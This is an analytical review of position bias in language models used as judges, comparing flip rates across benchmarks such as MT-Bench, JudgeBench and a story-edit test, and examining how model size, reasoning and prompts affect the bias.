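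When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-5.4 reversed more verdicts on MT-Bench than GPT-4.1, released eleven months earlier (11.4% against 7.8%), but far fewer on JudgeBench (10.5% against 18.1%).

### Flip rates on the harder benchmark

JudgeBench is harder for most judges than MT-Bench because they have to determine which answer is correct, for example in mathematics or coding. The mean flip rate of the 17 judges rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini have the steepest increases, each to about three times its MT-Bench rate.

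Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, reversing about 2% of their verdicts. The improvement is small, since each reversed 7 or 8 of 350 verdicts and would have reversed 12 or 13 at its MT-Bench rate. Their advantage over the other judges is much larger. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reversed about 133.

A likely reason is that JudgeBench is easy for these two models, which picked the correct answer on about 96% of the items. An error in a proof is there in either order, so a judge that can find it should give the same verdict both times. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer experts would prefer, and many pairs may have no clear winner. Because the two models made so few errors on JudgeBench, though, they could not have reversed many verdicts there, whatever the cause.

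These flip rates still include changes that would have happened without a swap. For ten of the judges, including all eight from 2026, Norman and colleagues ran each prompt three times and reported how often a single run matched the majority. When one of the three runs differs from the other two, two of the three possible comparisons between runs disagree, so two runs disagree about twice as often as a single run differs from the majority. DeepSeek's runs on MT-Bench differed from the majority 4.3% of the time, which implies that two runs of the same prompt disagree on about 8.6% of pairs, almost as many as the 8.8% in its flip rate.

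The same subtraction gives an excess below 7 points for every 2026 judge on both benchmarks, close to the maximum of 6 that Lukassen and colleagues found with other pairs and newer models. For GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, the excess is at least 25 points. These estimates are rough and assume that the flip rates come from single runs, not majority verdicts. If they do, the two studies agree fairly well about the judges of 2026, despite using different pairs, prompts and rules on ties.

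### How a consistent judge can still be biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study (0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs), but it also had the largest net position preference and the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both reliability (0.988) and net preference. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox.

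The paradox disappears once we consider what each test holds constant. Repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so a pull towards one position acts the same way every time. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a judge at temperature 0 that compares two answers of equal length picks the first whenever

γ(s_A − s_B) + β_pos > 0

where, as before, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β_pos its pull towards the first position. If β_pos is positive and the two answers differ in quality by less than β_pos/γ, the first answer wins in both orders, however often we repeat the prompt. Such a judge has perfect test–retest reliability, and its flip rate is the share of pairs that fall within that margin. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not help, because every run has the same bias.

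MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench as Qwen, but two runs of an identical prompt disagreed about 11% of the time, so repeated runs would remove some of its reversals. Reliable judges are not necessarily biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and reversed only 3.5% of its verdicts.

Norman and colleagues recommend that when a judge's test–retest reliability is above 0.95, users also check that its net preference is below 10 points. GPT-4o-mini passes this check on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.959 and a net preference of 4.7 points, yet it reversed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. It would be safer to measure the flip rate on pairs like those the judge will compare.

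### Small judges that choose the second answer

The strongest order effect in a recent judge comes from a test on news summaries. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive models compare pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarize the same 100 articles. The judges ran at temperature 0 and saw each pair in both orders. They had to reply with a single letter to choose the first summary, the second or a tie, and the prompt included no instruction to ignore the order.

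| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The paper's percentages cover only the pairs where a judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5's 87% for the second position is 794 of 908 such pairs. The main experiments use 1,000 pairs. If this one did too, Haiku changed its verdict on 91% of all pairs and chose the second summary both times on 79%. GPT-4o-mini would have changed its verdict on 33% of all pairs, and DeepSeek on 14%.

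The paper's statistical model supports that denominator. It sets the log-odds that a judge prefers the first summary to the second at 2θ + 2β, where θ is the first summary's advantage in quality and β is the judge's bias towards the first position. Zhang and colleagues estimate β at about −2.35 for Haiku, so when Haiku names a winner between two equally good summaries, it should choose the second about 99% of the time. The estimates for GPT-4o-mini (−0.57) and DeepSeek (−0.11) imply 76% and 55%.

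Haiku's result is hard to reconcile with its flip rate of only 12.3% on MT-Bench, but the task and the prompt differed. A judge that must answer with one letter cannot compare the summaries in writing first, and SummEval may contain more close pairs. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that a model with a low order effect on one benchmark can have a higher one on another.

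GPT-4o-mini's preferred position is also uncertain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini chose answer A in most of its verdicts on 21 questions (p = 0.024), and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (p = 0.458, not significant). Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini.

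However, the experiment cannot establish this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and the larger GPT-4o wrote every answer B. A judge that favors its own style would produce the same result, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The method also raises doubt about what "A" meant. The paper describes a random order on each trial, yet on the median question only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts departed from the majority. If A meant the first position, a judge that consistently preferred one text would split its verdicts about evenly between A and B. If A meant a particular text, a majority for A would not show a preference for a position.

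### Successive models from the same companies

A trend across all these judges reflects both the models' age and differences between companies. Comparing a company's newer model with its older one removes some of the influence of company differences. Flip rates from Norman and colleagues allow three such comparisons.

| Older and newer judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4% → 4.1% | 14.6% → 8.5% |
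| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.4 | 7.8% → 11.4% | 18.1% → 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 12.7% → 13.7% | 38.0% → 19.6% |

The flip rate on JudgeBench fell by more than 40% in each case, but on MT-Bench it fell for Anthropic's model and rose for both of OpenAI's. The clearest improvement is therefore on questions with a correct answer, where being better at telling answers apart should help most. The OpenAI judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also improved on preference pairs, with the excess falling from 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21 for GPT-4o and 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

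These comparisons do not show why order effects fell. A newer model may be larger or smaller than its predecessor, and its training data and methods also differ. GPT-6.1 Sol reasons before it answers, unlike GPT-4o, but with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same excess as GPT-6.1 Sol. A recent release date does not guarantee a small excess, since the typed decision models of 2026 had an excess of 8 to 24 points on the same pairs.

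Comparisons with 2023 are harder still, because the prompts and pairs have changed along with the judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs in the first test by Zheng and colleagues, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 95% in the 2026 test. But each 2023 pair consisted of deliberately similar answers from a single model, so part of the 30-point difference comes from the 2026 pairs being easier. The comparison between GPT-4o and the 2026 judges uses one prompt and one set of pairs, but Lukassen and colleagues still decline to attribute the differences to size or training, because the companies disclose only some of the models' sizes and none of their training data.

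## Why do strong judges still reverse themselves on close pairs?

A judge reverses itself when its bias toward a position outweighs the difference it detects between two answers. Stronger judges detect more differences, which removes most reversals on ordinary pairs, but nearly identical answers have few differences to detect. In a 2026 benchmark built from such pairs, the median model flipped on 41% of the pairs where it picked a winner in both orders, and one frontier model flipped on two-thirds. Other experiments mostly support this explanation. They also show that a judge's bias can vary by task, favoring the first answer on one and the second on another.

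### Two edits of one story

Lech Mazur (2026), who publishes language model benchmarks, released a test of position bias in April 2026. Each of its 193 cases starts from one text, nearly always a short story. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each make the same small edit to it, which gives two versions that differ very little. The judge sees both versions but not the editing request. It rates each from 1 to 7 and then answers "1", "2", "tie" or "insufficient". A second prompt shows the same versions in the opposite order.

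The first release of Mazur's test covered 27 judges. On average, they picked the first-shown story 63.3% of the time, and the median judge flipped on 44.8% of the pairs where it chose a side in both orders. *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on that release, reports a flip rate of 87.5% on one case, labeled "midnight bakery". Mazur has since extended the test to 36 models with similar results. They picked the first-shown story 64.3% of the time, and the median flip rate was 41.3%. Flip rates vary widely among frontier models: 27.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 44.4% for GPT-5.5, and 66.3% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. GPT-5.4 had written one of the two versions in every pair, so a preference for its own writing should have made its verdicts more consistent.

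Chance cannot explain most of these reversals, because random changes should favor the two positions equally. A first-shown rate of 64.3% and a flip rate of 41.3% together imply that, of every 100 pairs, a typical judge chose the first-shown story in both orders on about 35 and the second-shown story in both orders on about 6. These figures are rough because they combine an average with a median. We cannot subtract the reversals due to chance, because each judge answered each prompt only once (27 judges and 386 prompts make exactly the 10,422 answers in the first release).

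A judge can also get a low flip rate by avoiding a choice. In the first release, according to *Ingest*, Xiaomi's MiMo flipped on 19.8% of the pairs where it chose a side both times, but those were 54.9% of all pairs, and 30% of its answers were ties. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro combined few flips with few ties. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest net position preferences in the tests by Norman and colleagues, so a judge can be among the best on one benchmark and do badly on another. Mistral Large 3 was unusual in favoring the second story.

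### Is this worse than GPT-4 in 2023?

In 2023, GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of pairs of very similar answers. The median judge of 2026 flipped on 41%. The two tests differ in at least three ways that affect the result, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that judges have made no progress on close pairs.

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test and Mazur's flip rate treat ties differently. The 2023 test counted a tie in both orders as consistent and apparently counted a win that became a tie as inconsistent. Mazur's flip rate excludes both kinds of pair. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It calls 35 a tie both times, keeps the same winner on 30, reverses its choice on 30 and moves between a win and a tie on 5. Its rate is 35% under the 2023 rule and 50% under Mazur's (30 of 60). The tie option mattered in 2023, when the judges always called two identical answers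 a tie.

The tasks differ too. The 2023 pairs came from all eight categories of MT-Bench, and Mazur's are almost all stories. Zheng and colleagues found that consistency was only 42% for writing questions, but 86% for mathematics and for coding. A test on fiction alone would probably have given GPT-4 a worse figure than 35%.

Finally, the 2023 prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, while Mazur's asks only for ratings and a choice. We also don't know which set of pairs is closer. Each 2023 pair was two answers that GPT-3.5 sampled for the same question, while each of Mazur's is two models' edits of the same text. To measure progress on close pairs, someone would have to run old and new judges on the same ones.

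### A threshold model

A simple version of the model by Liu and colleagues shows how a judge can improve greatly and still flip on most close pairs. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to these judges. Let d be the difference in quality that a judge perceives between two answers, and b its fixed pull towards the first position. As before, a judge without randomness flips when the difference is too small to outweigh the pull, which here means when the size of d is below b. (If the pull favors the second answer, b is negative and its size sets the threshold.) When d is spread evenly between −D and D, and D is at least b, the flip rate is

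F = b / D

| Perceived differences, with b = 1 | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 50% |
| Spread evenly from −8 to 8 | 12.5% |
| Spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5 | 67% |

The top two rows could describe the same pairs before and after a judge becomes four times as sensitive to quality. The bottom row could show the improved judge on a benchmark of near-identical texts. The judge's pull toward one position is the same in every row, but someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that the judge had become worse.

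The flip rate depends only on the ratio of b to D, so a drop in the rate alone cannot show whether a judge's pull has weakened or the judge has become better at distinguishing quality. GPT-5.4 flipped on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs in the tests by Norman and colleagues and on 66.3% of Mazur's story pairs. With b fixed at 1, these rates correspond to differences spread over ±8.8 and ±1.5. In this model, the same pull can therefore produce both rates if GPT-5.4 judges the story pairs to be about six times closer. The comparison is only suggestive because GPT-5.4's reasoning settings and the rules on ties differed between the two tests.

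Statisticians have long used a version of this model with randomness added. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting judges for position bias, cites work from 1977 that adds an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Flips and the size of the quality gap

If the threshold model is right, flips should become rarer as the gap between two answers widens. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in over 150,000 judgments, although, as noted earlier, part of it is built into the paper's measure of the gap. On MT-Bench, each judge's consistency was lowest when a model won about 50% of its comparisons, meaning the two models were evenly matched, and rose as that share moved away from 50% in either direction.

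In a regression comparing the quality gap with other possible causes, the gap and the identity of the judge explained about equal amounts of the variation in consistency on MT-Bench. On DevBench, a benchmark of software design tasks, the judge's identity explained more than six times as much as the gap. The prompt's length had almost no effect. In terms of the threshold model, judges differ in b as well as in how accurately they estimate d.

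Human ratings avoid the circularity. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small or inexpensive judges compare texts that people had already rated. One set was 200 excerpts from school reading, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other was 200 tenth-grade essays graded from 1 to 6. The table gives flip rates for roughly the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings and the quarter with the largest, along with the share of all flips in which the judge chose the first-shown text.

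| Judge | Excerpts: closest | Excerpts: widest | Excerpts: flips to first | Essays: closest | Essays: widest | Essays: flips to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 26% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 81% | 47% | 100% |
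| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 22% | 5% | 86% |

In both sets, every judge flipped less on the pairs with the widest gaps. The direction of the flips is further evidence for a threshold. A judge that guessed on close pairs would split its flips about evenly between the positions, but in most rows nearly all the flips favored one position. GPT-5.4-nano is the main exception, and some of its flips may be due to chance because its output cannot be made fully repeatable.

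Under the model, no flips should occur once the gap exceeds b, yet some remained on the widest pairs. Brocai and Becker attribute these to disagreement about quality, with the judge perceiving little difference between texts that people rate far apart. The threshold applies to the difference the judge perceives, which may not be the real one. Conversely, a judge that perceives a large difference where none exists will give the same verdict in both orders. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported consistent but often wrong verdicts on mathematics questions.

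### Order effects under uncertainty

Another way to test the explanation is to take information away from the model. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two answers. The order of the answers had almost no effect when the model saw a passage containing the correct answer, a larger effect when the passage was missing, and the largest effect when both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question.

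Labruna and colleagues tested only three conditions, with no numerical scale of uncertainty, which is too little to support their description of the growth as exponential. The third condition also has no right answer. Their tests on real disagreements are closer to judging. These used 14,346 pairs of answers that people had scored differently, and 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum, where only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. Order effects were especially strong on these subjective tasks.

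Researchers can also measure uncertainty directly, from the probability a model gives to each option. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. It counted a question as flipped if the model's choice ever changed. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95.

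Within a single model and benchmark, the flips occurred mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. When one flipped and one stable question are drawn at random, the flipped one has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. This pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

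Ok and colleagues also found a second quantity that resembles b, each model's general preference for the letters A, B, C and so on. They estimated this preference from a small sample of questions. On the remaining questions, the answers that changed leaned towards the letters the model preferred. Correcting for the preference weakened this leaning but hardly changed how often the models flipped. In the simplest threshold model, removing the preference should also remove the flips. However, the correction used one average preference for all questions, so preferences that vary from question to question would remain.

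These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty causes the flips. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, credits an older version of this idea to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

### Near-perfect accuracy hides the pull

Since every flip on a pair with one correct answer includes a wrong verdict, accuracy limits how often a judge can flip. If A is its accuracy over both orders, then

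F ≤ 2(1 − A)

A judge with 96% accuracy can therefore flip on at most 8% of pairs, however strong its bias. Ok and colleagues derive the general limit for K options, F ≤ K(1 − A), with a maximum of 1, where F is the flip rate and A is accuracy. They also found that more accurate models flip less even where this limit had no effect, so the limit is not the only reason for the link. But because of the limit, an easy test cannot reveal a strong bias.

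In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 questions from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with the answer options in every possible order. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on the standard test, so Tamba concludes that finding no bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

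*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options of the American law school admission test and found no position bias in any of the eight models it tested. Frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers. GPT-5 scored 98.7% before the shuffle and 97.4% after it, a difference of one question in 77. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the letters it chooses follow the answer key, so an even spread of letters is little evidence of how strongly the model favors a position.

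The same paper found that small models changed 25–30% of their answers, but gained about as many correct answers as they lost. It concludes that the changes were random, but gains and losses would also balance if the models had a strong position bias, because a shuffle moves the correct option into the position a model favors about as often as it moves it out.

Researchers have to make the choice harder to see a strong model's position bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions of a legal exam and showed models only the four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time, far below the 25% of an even spread. This held whether the options were labeled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers, so the model was avoiding the position rather than the label. GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly.

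Norman and colleagues found a net position preference of only 1.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, where it could see the questions and the answers were easier to tell apart. A four-option exam is a different task from a pairwise comparison, so an underlying position preference might not carry over. Still, two strong models can look equally unbiased on an easy test even if one of them has such a preference.

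### A pull that changes direction

The threshold model treats b as a fixed property of the judge, but the evidence contradicts this. In the table from Brocai and Becker, GPT-5.4-mini had a flip rate of 20% on the school excerpts and 27% on the essays. It chose the first text in 97% of its flips on the excerpts and in 3% on the essays. This gives a net preference of about 9 points for the first position on the excerpts and 13 points for the second on the essays. Both Ministral models also favored different positions on the two tasks, while the two Gemma models favored the first text on both.

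Shi and colleagues found smaller shifts of this kind between benchmarks, but also a very large one. Llama 4 Scout gave consistent verdicts on 79% of MT-Bench comparisons, with hardly any position bias. On DevBench, it was consistent on only 12% and strongly favored the second answer.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, suggest one reason for these reversals. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare pairs of résumés, and pairs of paint colors for a child's room, with both options always drawn from the same one of four quality tiers. The models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The tier at which the preference switched varied. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini favored the first candidate only in the top tier, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two.

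If this pattern is general, b depends on how good the two answers are overall as well as on the judge. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model compares each option with a standard it learned in training and exaggerates the first option's distance from it, so a good first option looks even better and a poor one even worse.

This could explain the reversal that Brocai and Becker found, if the judges saw the excerpts as good writing and the students' essays as poor. But the two tasks also had different questions and prompts, and nobody has tested this explanation on them. The three models in *Fragile Preferences* are old and small. Gemma consistently preferred the first text, so not every judge reverses.

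A weaker form of the threshold rule still fits this evidence if each combination of judge, task and quality level has its own b. On any one task, a judge would still flip when the difference it detected between the answers was too small. But a judge's bias on one benchmark would not predict the direction of its bias on another, let alone the size.

### Is a flip between equally good answers an error?

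If two stories are equally good, neither choice is wrong, and a judge that always picks the first is only breaking ties. Yin and colleagues distinguish this from a distortion, in which the judge prefers one story but the order overrides that preference. At temperature 0, both cause the judge to reverse its verdict when the order is swapped, so Yin and colleagues tell them apart by raising the temperature, which adds randomness to the choice.

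In their example, which is close to the threshold model, option X has a value of 5, option Y has a value of 5.1, and the option shown first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option wins in either order, so the judge seems to have no preference. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value, X wins 62.5% of the time when shown first, and Y wins 87.5% of the time when shown first. Y then wins 62.5% of comparisons over both orders, which reveals the preference that the bonus had hidden.

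In the color test, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0, partly because Yin and colleagues had picked pairs in which neither color won consistently. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a significant preference for one color. In those eight, switching colors when the order changed was an error by the model's own standard, since it chose its less preferred color in one of the two orders. In the other four, Yin and colleagues could not tell a weak preference from none.

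Even when a close-pair flip is an error, it may matter little for ranking. Brocai and Becker explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by Δ, the difference in strength between the texts. When Δ is 0.1, the better text should win only 52.5% of the time, so a reversed verdict is barely evidence of a mistake. A reversal is strong evidence of a mistake when Δ is 3, because the better text should then win 95% of the time.

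Their results fit this argument. On the excerpts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two recovered the human ranking almost equally well (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the widest pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. With only 12 data points, the non-significant result does not show that overall consistency is uninformative.

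The argument also holds only if the judge sees every pair in both orders, as in Brocai and Becker's study. A judge that picks the first text both times then gives each text one win, so the effect of order cancels out. The argument does not apply to benchmarks that use one fixed order, or to preference training, where each verdict counts.

Unlike most judges, Mazur's could have called a tie, which makes their reversals harder to justify. A judge that picks whichever story comes first in both orders may not have mistaken the worse story for the better one, but it should have reported a tie. The benchmark has no human baseline, so we don't know how people would do on the same pairs. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as benchmarks increasingly compare leading models that perform almost equally well.

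## Is it size, reasoning or training that reduces order effects?

Reasoning has the clearest effect, at least on questions with a correct answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had GPT-5.6 judge the pairs in JudgeBench with reasoning on and off. When the order of the answers was swapped, it reversed 1.4% of its verdicts with reasoning and 9.7% without. Larger models also tend to have smaller order effects, but there are many exceptions, and in one model family the bias changed direction as the models grew. Training can strengthen or weaken order effects.

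### Size and exam questions

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, testing models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses MMLU's four-option questions and puts the correct answer in the same position in every question, first A, then B, C and D. A model without position bias would score the same each time.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. The models answered directly, answered directly after seeing five solved examples, or reasoned step by step as the prompt instructed. None used a built-in reasoning mode.

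| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
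| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The direct-answer results support this only for the smallest model, whose gap of 15.3 points is the largest. Among the other models, the gap does not fall steadily with size. It is 6.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 12.1 at 235 billion, and DeepSeek-V4 has a gap of 8.1 although the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2 has only 1.6.

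Size has a more consistent effect when the models reason step by step, with the gap in the Qwen family shrinking at each increase in model size, from 5.1 points to 2.7. Reasoning makes a bigger difference than size. It cut the average gap of the eight models from 8.0 points to 3.5, although GPT-5.2 did not change and DeepSeek-V3.2 got slightly worse. The results do not show whether reasoning reduced the models' bias towards a position or reduced the number of questions on which they had to guess.

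A prompt can also create position bias. The five examples widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 points to 56.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed, so the models may have copied the pattern. They call the effect on the largest models marginal, but GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points to 8.1 when the examples included step-by-step solutions.

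A small gap in English also doesn't guarantee a small gap in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages. The tests in other languages used 1,425 questions each, so chance could produce a gap of about two points, but not one of 20. The paper doesn't explain GPT-5.2's result in Chinese.

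### From exam questions to judging

A model may find it harder to judge close pairs than to answer exam questions, and so rely on position more. An exam question has short options, one of which is correct, while a judge compares two long answers, and often neither is simply correct.

The accuracy gap also measures something different from the flip rate. A judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first, minus its accuracy when the better answer comes second, is twice its net position preference. The results on exam questions are therefore evidence about a consistent lean towards one position, but provide little evidence about how many individual verdicts would stay the same if the answers were swapped.

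Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, measured this gap by having open models judge pairs of answers from RewardBench, with the better answer always first or always second.

| Judge | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | −29.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | −47.1 |
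| Qwen-1.5 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | +1.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | −0.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | +10.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | +11.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |

The two smallest Qwen judges strongly favored the second answer, the middle two favored neither, and the largest two favored the first. Size did reduce the damage to accuracy. When each judge saw the answers in the order that gave it lower accuracy, the 110B judge was right 75.7% of the time and the 4B judge 29.5%. But the 110B judge favored one position more strongly than the 7B and 32B judges did.

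A judge's overall gap can also be small when its gap in one category is large. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which test mathematics and code, Llama-3 8B scored 80.3% with the better answer first and 66.0% with it second. Its overall gap was only 1.2 points, so it must have scored higher with the better answer second in at least one other category.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Two models of different sizes usually differ in training too. Running one model with and without reasoning is a cleaner comparison because it keeps size and training constant. Subramanian did this with GPT-5.6 on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each shown in both orders. The prompt asked for only a verdict and a probability, so with reasoning off the judge could not compare the answers in writing.

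The same test covered other language models and 14 typed decision models, some of which appear below. Accuracy is based on the average of the judge's probabilities in the two orders.

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed by swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | On | 1.4% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On | 2.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Off | 9.7% | 84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 29.3% | 70.1% |
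| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 43.1% | 65.6% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 (27B) | Typed decision model | 7.7% | 81.1% |
| Clef (27B) | Typed decision model | 21.1% | 76.0% |
| Perplexity Decider Flash 1.2 (4.5B) | Typed decision model | 23.1% | 70.0% |
| Clef Flash (9B) | Typed decision model | 26.9% | 68.0% |
| Kev (4B) | Typed decision model | 38.6% | 66.6% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 flipped its verdict on 5 of the 350 pairs when the answers were swapped, down from 34 with reasoning off. It still chose the wrong answer on 24 pairs, at least 19 of them in both orders. Subramanian ran each prompt only once per order, so some of the remaining flips may be due to chance.

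The 9.7% without reasoning is close to the 10.5% that Norman and colleagues found on JudgeBench for GPT-5.4, also without reasoning. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a newer model in the same series improved little on this benchmark until it used reasoning.

Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on exam questions and describe models with built-in reasoning as almost immune to position bias. That claim is broad for the evidence, because they tested the built-in mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek, and one of these, DeepSeek-V4, already had a gap of just 1.5 points in English.

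Reasoning helps less reliably when there is no correct answer. On Mazur's pairs of nearly identical stories, Grok 4.20 flipped on 39.0% of the pairs with reasoning and 64.8% without. GPT-5.4 flipped more often with reasoning, on 66.3% of the pairs at its high reasoning setting and 57.4% without reasoning. These rates exclude ties, so part of either difference could come from a change in how often the model called a tie.

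This contrast fits the threshold model. Reasoning can uncover an error in a proof, but two versions of a story that differ by one small edit may contain nothing comparable to find, however long the judge thinks. But the threshold model does not predict that reasoning would make GPT-5.4 worse. Perhaps a judge that spends longer comparing the stories has more chance to find arguments for the one it initially favours, but nobody has tested this on Mazur's pairs.

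### Short explanations

Many judges write a brief explanation before the verdict instead of reasoning at length. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges with and without this explanation. It recorded the probability each judge assigned to each verdict, which shows a shift between the two answer orders even when the verdict stays the same.

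Let p be the judge's probability of preferring a given answer in one order and p′ its probability of preferring that answer after the swap. The mean absolute error averages |p − p′| over all pairs. The mean squared error averages (p − p′)², so it gives more weight to large shifts. If every shift is either 0 or 1, the two measures are equal.

| Judge and benchmark | Absolute error, with explanation | Absolute error, without | Squared error, with explanation | Squared error, without |
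|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

(The judges had to choose a winner, with no option to tie.)

The explanation had no consistent effect on the average shift. It reduced the shift on MT-Bench, but it left GPT-4o's unchanged and slightly increased Llama's on RewardBench. But the squared error was higher with an explanation in all four cases, and Wang, Zhang and Choi conclude that explanations make extreme position bias more common.

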